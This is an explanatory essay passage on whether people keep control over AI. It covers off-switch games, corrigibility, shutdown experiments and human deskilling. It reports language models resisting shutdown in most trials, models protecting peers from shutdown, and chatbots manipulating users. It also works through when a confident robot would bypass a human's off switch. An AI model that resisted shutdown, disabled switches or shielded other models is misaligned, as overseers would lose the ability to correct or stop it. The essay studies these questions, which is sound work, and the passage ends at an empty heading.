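The "corrupted" correction does supply a reason. It adds a flag to the state that records whether the robot is corrupted. While the flag is on, the robot's reward has the opposite sign, so the model predicts that the corrupted robot will choose whatever reduces human power most. When a healthy robot looks ahead to that future, it reverses the sign of the total again, so that it counts the loss of human power as harm.

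Even a tiny chance of corruption could change what the robot does with the destroy button. Consider an invented case that uses the earlier numbers with p = q = 0.01, in which a corrupted robot ignores the pause button and leaves the person with one goal. The destroy button still works, and the person would press it at once. In this case, a chance of corruption of about 1 in 180,000 per step is enough to make the destroy button worth enabling.

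Those assumptions are generous, because the active robot in Heitzig and Potham's example can disable the destroy button whenever the person hasn't just pressed it, and a corrupted robot would presumably do so at the first opportunity. Adding the flag would achieve little unless the healthy robot could make a commitment that still bound it once corrupted, or someone built a button that the robot couldn't disable. The person would also have to notice the corruption and react to it, which the fixed probabilities p and q don't allow.

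The 2026 version of this correction also seems to contain a mistake. The 2025 version reverses the sign of the robot's total reward, which works as intended, but the 2026 version reverses the sign of a logarithm. With a discount of 0.99, a person who keeps 100 effective goals over a very long future has a long-term score of 0 bits on the 2026 scale. If a corrupted robot leaves the person with one goal, the score should be about −6.6 bits. Reversing the sign makes it +6.6, so the healthy robot would rate becoming corrupted as an improvement. The 2025 version is therefore the better starting point for implementing the correction.

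### What the experiment tested

The two papers contain only one experiment, a small one from 2025. A simulated person and a robot share a grid of cells, and a locked door stands between the person and the cell they want to reach. Only the robot can fetch the key and open the door. The robot doesn't know which cell the person wants and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

Heitzig and Potham first trained the model of the person, then trained the robot to increase that person's power. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the person's way. The training did not reward any of those steps individually, although it included temporary bonuses for exploring.

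This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions in a world small enough for the computer to store a separate value for every situation. The experiment had no pause or destroy button, no commitments, and no chance that the robot would fail or become corrupted. It also didn't compare the robot with one that pursued a different objective. The most important limitation for the question of control is that the robot's help lasts without the robot. Once the door is open and the robot has moved aside, the person can reach the same cells even if the robot disappears. Conditional power and power after removal therefore rise together, so the experiment can't show what the robot would do if it could increase one only by reducing the other.

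The 2025 paper describes how neural networks could extend the method to larger worlds. Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether the second stage of training would settle on a stable answer, because the robot's policy affects the person's power, which determines the reward that trains the policy. In 2026 they promised a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and testing the approach, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

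There also appears to be no published independent critique of either paper, although Heitzig and Potham themselves call for thorough red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system fail. The closest independent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose assistants maximized a user's effective empowerment and sometimes reduced a bystander's. Their study used a different measure and was not about whether people could switch the assistant off.

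## Off switches and AI systems that are willing to be corrected

Heitzig and Potham's model leaves out people's reasons for pressing an off switch, but a robot that takes those reasons into account may have an incentive to keep the switch working. A *corrigible* AI is disposed to let people correct, redirect or shut it down. People clearly have more power while an AI stays corrigible, but they might have only its dependable cooperation, not robust control.

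### Why an uncertain robot waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth some amount U to a human. The robot wants the human to get as much value as possible, but it doesn't know U. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which gives the human U.
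- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of benefiting the human by 10 and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human knows U and always chooses well, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by 4 on average if it leaves the switch alone.

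Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. If the switch is pressed for a reason unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike, the press gives the robot no such information, and it has no reason to prefer waiting.

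Human error weakens the incentive to wait. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting in this example is worth 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε, which is more than 4 only if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. The incentive also weakens as the robot becomes more confident, which can be seen by changing only the probability that the action is good in the same example.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a rational human | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
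|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99.9% sure it is right would bypass a human who is right 99 times out of 100. This would be correct if its confidence were justified, but the robot would make the same calculation if its confidence were mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to wait is

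Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term rewards the robot for consulting someone whose choices track U. The second is what it would lose if someone overruled it at random. With a rational human and μ = 1, the incentive is about 0.40 when σ is 2 but only 0.004 when σ is 0.5.

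Their example of a human the robot shouldn't defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is unlikely to use an off switch well.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

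### When deferring is the wrong choice

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

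| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs older code without asking and waits only when the code is newer. The AI bypasses the person half the time under this plan, which is the best one even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares their goals completely.

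According to Garber and colleagues, an AI never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything the person knows, and it can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. They also give cases where each knows something the other doesn't, and telling the person more, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the assumption that the robot learns from the human but limits the human's rationality. Uncertainty is then necessary for the robot not to disable its off switch.

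Even where the robot does wait, the human's power depends on its decision to do so.

| | Robot waits | Robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Human presses the switch | Off | Action goes ahead |
| Human doesn't press | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |

Neither row contains "off" in both columns, so the human can't ensure that the robot stops. The human can stop it only if its policy is to wait, so this power is conditional. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect the robot to choose that policy. If an engineer made it physically impossible to bypass the switch, that would remove the right-hand column, and the human could then stop the robot whatever it believed about U.

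### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Even a working off switch is little use if the AI system persuades people not to press it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. The chatbot could manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window after the user closes the first.

In their model, the AI makes a decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the AI decides how to respond, and it then either shuts down or continues. The human ends up with some utility, where 0 is a neutral level. Carey and Everitt define three properties of an AI's policy:

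- It is *obedient* if a request for shutdown is certain to shut down the AI and any other agents it has created.
- It *ensures vigilance* if the human always requests shutdown when, on the information they have, stopping the AI has a higher expected utility than letting it continue.
- It is *cautious* if shutting the AI down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

A policy with all three properties is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never gives the human an expected utility below 0. If stopping is better on the available information, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI stops. If the human doesn't request it, continuing must be at least as good as stopping. So the human does at least as well as they would by always stopping the AI, and caution guarantees that always stopping it has an expected utility of at least 0.

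Caution is needed because an AI could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a sensible person would then never ask it to stop. For example, people wouldn't ask a car's AI to shut down if that would trap them inside. Caution sets a minimum for how well off people are after the AI is removed, but how much this protects them depends on how "neutral" is defined. If neutral means bare survival, a cautious AI could still leave people with very little when it stops.

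Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*. A shutdown-aligned AI stops whenever stopping would be better for the human given what the human knows, whether or not they ask. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they request. It has worked out what they want, so it still shuts down in the right cases. But if users came to care only about whether the chatbot obeyed them, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

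The model also separates the AI's decision to stop from its actually stopping, so it can represent two arrangements that both count as obedient. In one, the AI receives a request to stop and carries it out, so it obeys only as long as its policy is to do so. In the other, the request cuts the power directly, whatever the AI decides next. Even the direct switch can fail because of something the AI did earlier, such as passing its work to another system.

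Several known methods produce part of what Carey and Everitt want. *Utility indifference* gives the AI a compensating reward so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But the AI doesn't prepare for being shut down, so it might still build other agents that ignore the switch. *Causal indifference* makes the AI plan for a shutdown request as if its behaviour couldn't affect whether one came. This removes its reason to build such agents, but gives it no reason to keep people properly informed.

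Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes the three properties as constraints, and it works whenever some policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this utility could build an AI to maximize it directly, and would have much less need for an off switch.

### People's prospects with the AI on and off

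Alex Turner, whose POWER measure averages over many possible goals, proposed a simpler way to say what corrigibility is good for. An AI is *non-obstructive* if turning it on doesn't make people worse off for any goal in a chosen set:

V(g | on, π) ≥ V(g | off) for every goal g in the set.

Here V is how well a person can expect to do if they pursue g as well as they can, and π is the AI's policy. Without the AI, a passenger in the parked car can stay put or walk next door. An AI that drives anywhere the passenger asks is non-obstructive, because the passenger can still achieve both of those goals and can now achieve six others. An AI that locks the door obstructs the goal of walking next door.

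The left-hand side of the inequality depends on the AI's policy. It is conditional power, calculated one goal at a time, so an AI that passes the test today can fail it tomorrow even if nobody alters the switch, the car or the person. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the AI's policy, because "off" here means the AI was never activated. The inequality therefore doesn't measure how people would manage if an AI stopped after twenty years of being non-obstructive, when they could have forgotten how to do everything it did for them.

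Carey and Everitt proved that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in people's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. This is a strong argument for off switches over AI systems that merely guess correctly when to stop. If people's values might change, or if the designers misunderstood them, only an AI that people can stop is sure to leave them no worse off than shutdown would. But non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so an indispensable AI can still be non-obstructive.

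The comparison also depends on what would happen without the AI. If some other system would destroy everything, almost any AI counts as non-obstructive. An AI would fail the strict test if it gave advice that made one goal slightly harder to reach and another far easier, so Turner has suggested allowing a small margin for such cases. Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigible systems, not as a rule for an AI to calculate. Nobody can check the inequality for a wide range of goals in advance, so people would still want to be able to correct the AI.

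### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that designers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI that aims only to help a designated person or group, the *principal*, to understand it, guide it, modify it and shut it down. It would have no separate goal of being harmless or improving the world.

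An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays on. An AI that wants to be corrigible and also wants to cure a disease therefore has a reason to resist shutdown until it has found the cure. If it wants only to be corrigible, its only reason to stay on is to remain available as its principal's tool, and an order to shut down overrides that reason.

Potham and Harms also suggest that a mostly corrigible AI might become more so, because it would help its principal find and fix its remaining faults. They call this an *attractor basin*, by analogy with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere nearby. An AI with slightly wrong values would instead try to protect them from change. Harms argues that corrigibility is also a simpler idea than human values and so an easier target for training.

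Their examples show how narrow the target behavior is. If the AI notices that a refrigerator door is open, it may close it to prevent spoilage that the principal couldn't reverse, and should then tell the principal. If the principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry and it donates the unexpired tins to a food bank instead, it has failed, because it was pursuing something other than the principal's ability to direct it.

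Heitzig and Potham's robot may block its own shutdown if shutting it down would take other options away from people. Potham and Harms's AI would give priority to the principal's control over the AI itself, so the loss of those other options would not justify blocking a shutdown.

Harms has since found serious faults in the theory. An earlier formula for corrigibility rewarded the AI for outcomes that suited the values a person's actions expressed, and subtracted a term for how things turned out, by other people's standards, when a person acted on their real values. An AI could raise its score by making outcomes in the second case as bad as possible. Since people normally act on their real values, the formula would have rewarded the AI for ruining the world. The subtraction caused the problem, as a minus sign also did with Heitzig and Potham's corrupted robot, and Harms discarded the formula.

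Harms also came to think that the basin picture makes the plan look easier than it is. A small change to an AI's internal workings could greatly change how corrigible it is, and fixing the last few faults might require building a very different system. Tests may also stop revealing faults before they are all gone. Harms still regards corrigibility as the best available target. Potham and Harms propose training and testing models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but report no results.

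### Safeguards the AI must want to honour

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, shaping what an AI wants, from *option control*, shaping what it can do. An AI decides whether to seek power it shouldn't have by comparing its best way of doing so with its best alternative. Designers can therefore make it value the alternative more, make the attempt less likely to succeed, or reduce what it would gain.

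Corrigibility is a form of motivation control, and the mechanical release handle is a form of option control. Many safeguards that look like limits on an AI in fact depend on some AI's motivations.

| Safeguard | Does the AI have to want to honour it? |
|---|---|
| Training the AI to accept shutdown | Yes |
| Making it uncertain about what people want | Yes, since it could act without waiting |
| A shutdown command that the AI carries out | Yes |
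| A power cut-off that the AI can't reach or influence | No |
| Isolation from outside networks | No, as long as the isolation holds |
| A second AI that monitors the first | The first doesn't, but the second does |

Safeguards add to robust control only if they don't rely on any AI's motives. People who trust an AI's good motives are assuming it won't take certain actions that it is still able to take.

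Sometimes people can control an AI system whatever its motives are. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no way of knowing that people could shut it down and no way to stop them, so they would have the same control over it even if it wanted above all to keep running.

Carlsmith thinks researchers have focused too much on the extremes: systems that people could trust with any amount of power, and restrictions that would hold whatever a system's motives. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith also expects it to become hard to avoid *global vulnerability*, in which people keep power only because AI systems choose not to take it, or because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed. Relying on powerful AI systems to restrain one another leaves people in trouble if the systems act together or if each separately stops following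 instructions.

### Whether a disposition is enough

There is a good case for relying on an AI's well-grounded disposition to accept correction, because a physical limit covers only the actions that someone thought to prevent, and a more capable AI will find more ways around it. An AI that aims to keep itself open to human correction would do so even in situations nobody had foreseen. Carey and Everitt quote a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues that includes a tendency to repair broken shutdown mechanisms or at least report them, which a switch cannot do for itself. The disposition needn't resemble human virtue, provided it produces safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

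The case against relying on an AI's willingness to be corrected starts with how reliable that willingness would have to be. Suppose an AI accepts correction in 99.9% of the situations where it could successfully resist people, and it meets a thousand such situations. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that it resists at least once. Adding a physical limit that stopped nine in ten attempts would cut the chance that any attempt succeeded to about 10%. That figure is optimistic, because the limit is tested only when the AI is trying to get past it, and a capable AI would look for the one attempt in ten that works.

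An AI's willingness to be corrected can also change. Someone may retrain or steal the AI, or it may meet circumstances unlike those in its training. People would then lose control when they needed it, even if a sufficiently settled disposition not to resist correction could count as an inability to resist while it lasted. This is the main reason to treat corrigibility as conditional power, however valuable it is.

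Some people argue that an AI should accept correction only when it judges the correction legitimate, because an AI that obeys its principal unconditionally would obey a dictator. A feudal king needed his lords and a modern autocrat needs a security service, but someone with sufficiently capable and obedient AI might not need anyone's help. Harms accepts that misuse is probably the greatest drawback of pure corrigibility. If its principal told it to build a biological weapon, the corrigible AI that Harms describes would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and would then build it.

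Critics add that unconditional obedience doesn't prevent manipulation. An AI with its own preferences could follow every instruction while influencing which instructions it received. One proposal is for the AI to instead accept a correction only if its original designers would have wanted that correction, had they been well enough informed.

This proposal leaves the AI itself to decide what the designers would have wanted. People lose little by letting it refuse correction if its judgement is sound, but if training has distorted its judgement, it may reject the correction that would fix the distortion, for the same reason that an overconfident robot in the off-switch game doesn't wait for the human. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the proposal gives up instructability for alignment, and so loses the guarantee that covers mistakes about people's values.

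It seems better to let an AI refuse tasks than to let it resist shutdown. An AI that declines to build a weapon but never resists shutdown denies a dictator its help without taking control from anyone. But a dictator who can shut an AI down can probably also retrain it until it complies. Preventing that requires limits on who may modify the AI, and laws and institutions can impose those limits without leaving the decision to the AI.

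### Whether current systems comply

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports the results of more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of simple tasks and was told partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still completed later tasks.

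*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that, with no instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the prompt made clear that this applied even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Surprisingly, models were consistently less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

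Researchers disagree about what this shows. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the same setting and found that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. It no longer resisted shutdown when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first. Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete their tasks, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive, but they dispute that clearer instructions eliminate the resistance in every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

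The reason a model resists shutdown matters for choosing a remedy, and clearer instructions are an easy one. It matters less for whether people have control, because a model that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish its arithmetic has still disabled it. The off-switch literature has always predicted that ordinary goals would lead to resistance, without any wish to survive. The experiments measured human power that depended on the model's cooperation, which varied with the wording of the prompt. Someone who needs to stop a system in an emergency may not have given it the right instruction beforehand.

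Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models acted to save other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human reluctance to let others come to harm. Whatever the explanation, this behavior is a risk for any plan that relies on one AI to switch off another.

In an October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence supports it but has significant flaws, not that it is unlikely. They gave self-preservation and strategic deception the same rating. For situational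 awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the balance of evidence was slightly negative.

The most common flaw in the 19 studies was that their tests were artificial. None gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, and Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically. The review covered models only up to mid-2025, and by the time it was published these were one generation behind the most capable systems.

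## Whether people can still manage when the AI is gone

The figures for power after removal have so far come from models in which someone sets the AI's policy to "off". In a real workplace, people can remove the AI for a while and record what they can still do. The result may not hold for long, because power after removal can shrink even while the AI cooperates perfectly. People's skills may fade or never form, and organizations may drop the staff and routines that did the work before the AI was introduced. Stopping the AI may also come to cause so much disruption that nobody chooses to do it, even though the off switch works.

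### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's performance is often measured by the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226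 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval was 0.53 to 0.89.

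*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

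| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | Without it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using it on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study's central estimate. However, the AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Some also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

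Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, and doctors who are used to prompts may look less carefully when there are none. That effect could fade soon after the AI is gone, whereas a lasting loss of skill would remain until the doctor retrained. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, citing a three-year study in which unassisted detection rates held steady after doctors began using AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, also concludes that the Polish study doesn't show a lasting loss. Even a temporary drop would affect patients in the first weeks after a hospital suddenly lost its AI.

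In the Polish study, the AI's apparent benefit also depends on the baseline. A manager who looked only at the months after the AI arrived would see a rate of 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, and would credit it with a gain of 2.9 percentage points. That gap is the doctors' dependence, which is their conditional power minus their power after removal. But both rates are below the doctors' rate of 28.4% before they had the AI, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may also have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unassisted work that exposure to AI had already made worse.

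### Skills that never form

People who learn a job with AI may never have been able to do it without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomized trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need most if the assistant produced faulty code or stopped working.

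*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. It reports that people asked more often when help was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may be because those who needed help were more likely to ask for it.

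How people use the AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs that AI was replacing practice. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved more slowly, but this was not the case among users on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those whose records shifted more towards this pattern even performed better without AI. One explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who have used it to learn. People who use AI to learn and people who use it in place of practice can produce equally good work while it is available, so only a test without it shows the difference.

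Trainee doctors may also learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who learned conventionally, although the study included only six doctors.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that people in controlled experiments repeatedly perform better with AI, but that their ability to work without it afterwards either stays the same or declines, depending heavily on how the AI interacts with them. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning but are small, while records of how millions of people use AI don't show what they could do without it.

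### What organizations forget

An organization can lose an ability without any of its staff noticing. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people. For more than a decade, the company had used specialized software to account for its fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over time. The software was not AI, but it did work that the accountants would otherwise have needed to understand. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to them.

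The accountants couldn't say which features the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had been doing. Months later they noticed that the balance sheet didn't add up. The old software had automatically made an adjustment to the value of the assets, and nobody had made it for two years. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another, who had started after the software arrived, had never learned.

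They recovered by studying the regulations, working out the old software's methods from its past reports, and writing manuals for one another. They also paid the old software's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. This is encouraging evidence that people can regain an ability, but it took time and some help from the company whose product they had just dropped. People who lost an AI system because its supplier had failed or turned against them could not count on that help. The study is also small, since only three of the people interviewed had used both systems.

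A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes how this kind of loss reinforces itself. When software is reliable, people pay less attention to what it does, practise less and check its results less carefully. They then understand less, and so rely on it more. Workers and managers may not notice the loss until the software fails or someone replaces it.

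Ordinary staffing decisions can have the same effect even if every remaining worker is as skilled as before. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A screening programme that kept only the staff it still needed would have about 56% of its former reading capacity if the AI stopped. The programme would have good reasons for the cut, since it would be finding more cancers at lower cost.

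### When institutions no longer need people

The same process could weaken people's influence over society as a whole. In a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. People can influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have leverage because institutions depend on their work and thought, even when nobody deliberately uses that leverage. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government came to rely on taxes from AI companies' profits instead.

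Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper and better AI can outcompete one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or affect important decisions, and perhaps unable to get what they need to survive. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none deceived anyone or conspired with other systems.

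Human ownership of AI systems may not keep people in general in control. Ownership gives power to the owners, who may be few, and competition may push even them to let their systems act without waiting for human approval. An owner who would lose the business by intervening has limited control over it.

Others point out that past technologies also replaced much human work and mostly left people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economies still needed people despite those technologies. Their argument therefore depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role, including new ones. If people remained essential to even a few important kinds of work, they would keep some leverage, though it might belong mainly to those who could do that work.

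The link between work and political power is also weaker than the argument implies. Many governments support people who pay little tax, and many dictators have ignored the wishes of populations whose labour they needed. Needing people's labour may still limit how badly a government treats them, since even dictators have needed people to farm, build and fight, but AI that could do all three would remove that limit.

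People might also notice what was happening and agree to stop it, but they would have to do so while individual companies and countries gained by breaking the agreement, and before they had lost the influence needed to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own and strengthening democratic institutions. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a convincing plan. The argument is a plausible account of incentives, but it is a forecast, and the studies of doctors and accountants don't test it.

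If people could still do the work, removing the AI would restore their leverage, because institutions would need them again. But people who have lost their leverage can't make a government or company switch off its AI systems. So a society could keep the skills to manage without AI while most of its members had no say in whether to stop using it.

### Options that fall out of use

An AI that follows people's wishes may gradually change those wishes. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes a simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options with equal average rewards. Random outside influences slightly change how much the person values each option. Over 10,000 choices, these influences mostly cancelled out, and the person kept choosing all four.

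The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it judged the person would value most. Each recommendation also slightly raised the value the person placed on that option. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing one option almost every time. The AI was truthful, had no aims of its own and started with accurate knowledge of what the person valued.

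Small nudges can have a large effect if they all favour the same option, because they accumulate. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them with a typical size of 1 will usually leave a total drift of about 100. But 10,000 nudges of only 0.005 towards the same option add up to 50.

Keeping the AI's view of the person fixed at their original values reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of an option worked better. Both the problem and this remedy follow fairly directly from how the researchers built the simulation, as they acknowledge for the remedy. The simulation shows that an obedient and honest AI could narrow people's choices, but not how often real ones do.

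It also doesn't show a loss of power, because someone who now always picks the first option still has all four. People do lose power if the options they stop using disappear. For example, a restaurant may close because an app has stopped recommending it, and switching off the app then won't bring the restaurant back.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to score how each action affects people's future options separately from how well it satisfies their present wishes. The systems would give special weight to any goal that an action made harder to reach, so that gains elsewhere couldn't simply cancel out the loss. They argue that AI systems must increasingly make this assessment because people often don't notice that they are losing control. They may be right, but people's options would then depend on the AI continuing to assess them honestly.

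### When nobody wants to switch it off

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a week with an AI and could handle 600 without it. The AI develops a fault and starts getting half its cases wrong. The office should switch it off, because 600 correct decisions are better than 500. Now suppose most of the clerks left years ago, so the office could handle only 100 cases without the AI. Its best choice is then to leave the faulty AI running, because 500 correct decisions are still better than 100.

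In both situations the office has the same switch and the same legal right to use it, but the error rate that justifies switching the AI off is different. With the clerks, the office should stop the AI once it gets more than 40% of cases wrong, but without them, it should do so only once the AI gets more than 90% wrong.

Rebuilding the old capacity might still be worthwhile in the long run. But managers would have to accept leaving most cases unhandled for a time, and they might leave their jobs before seeing the benefit. The Finnish company's accounting manager saw the return of hands-on knowledge as a gain, but thought the business needed more automation because its profit margins were thin.

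### Keeping a way back

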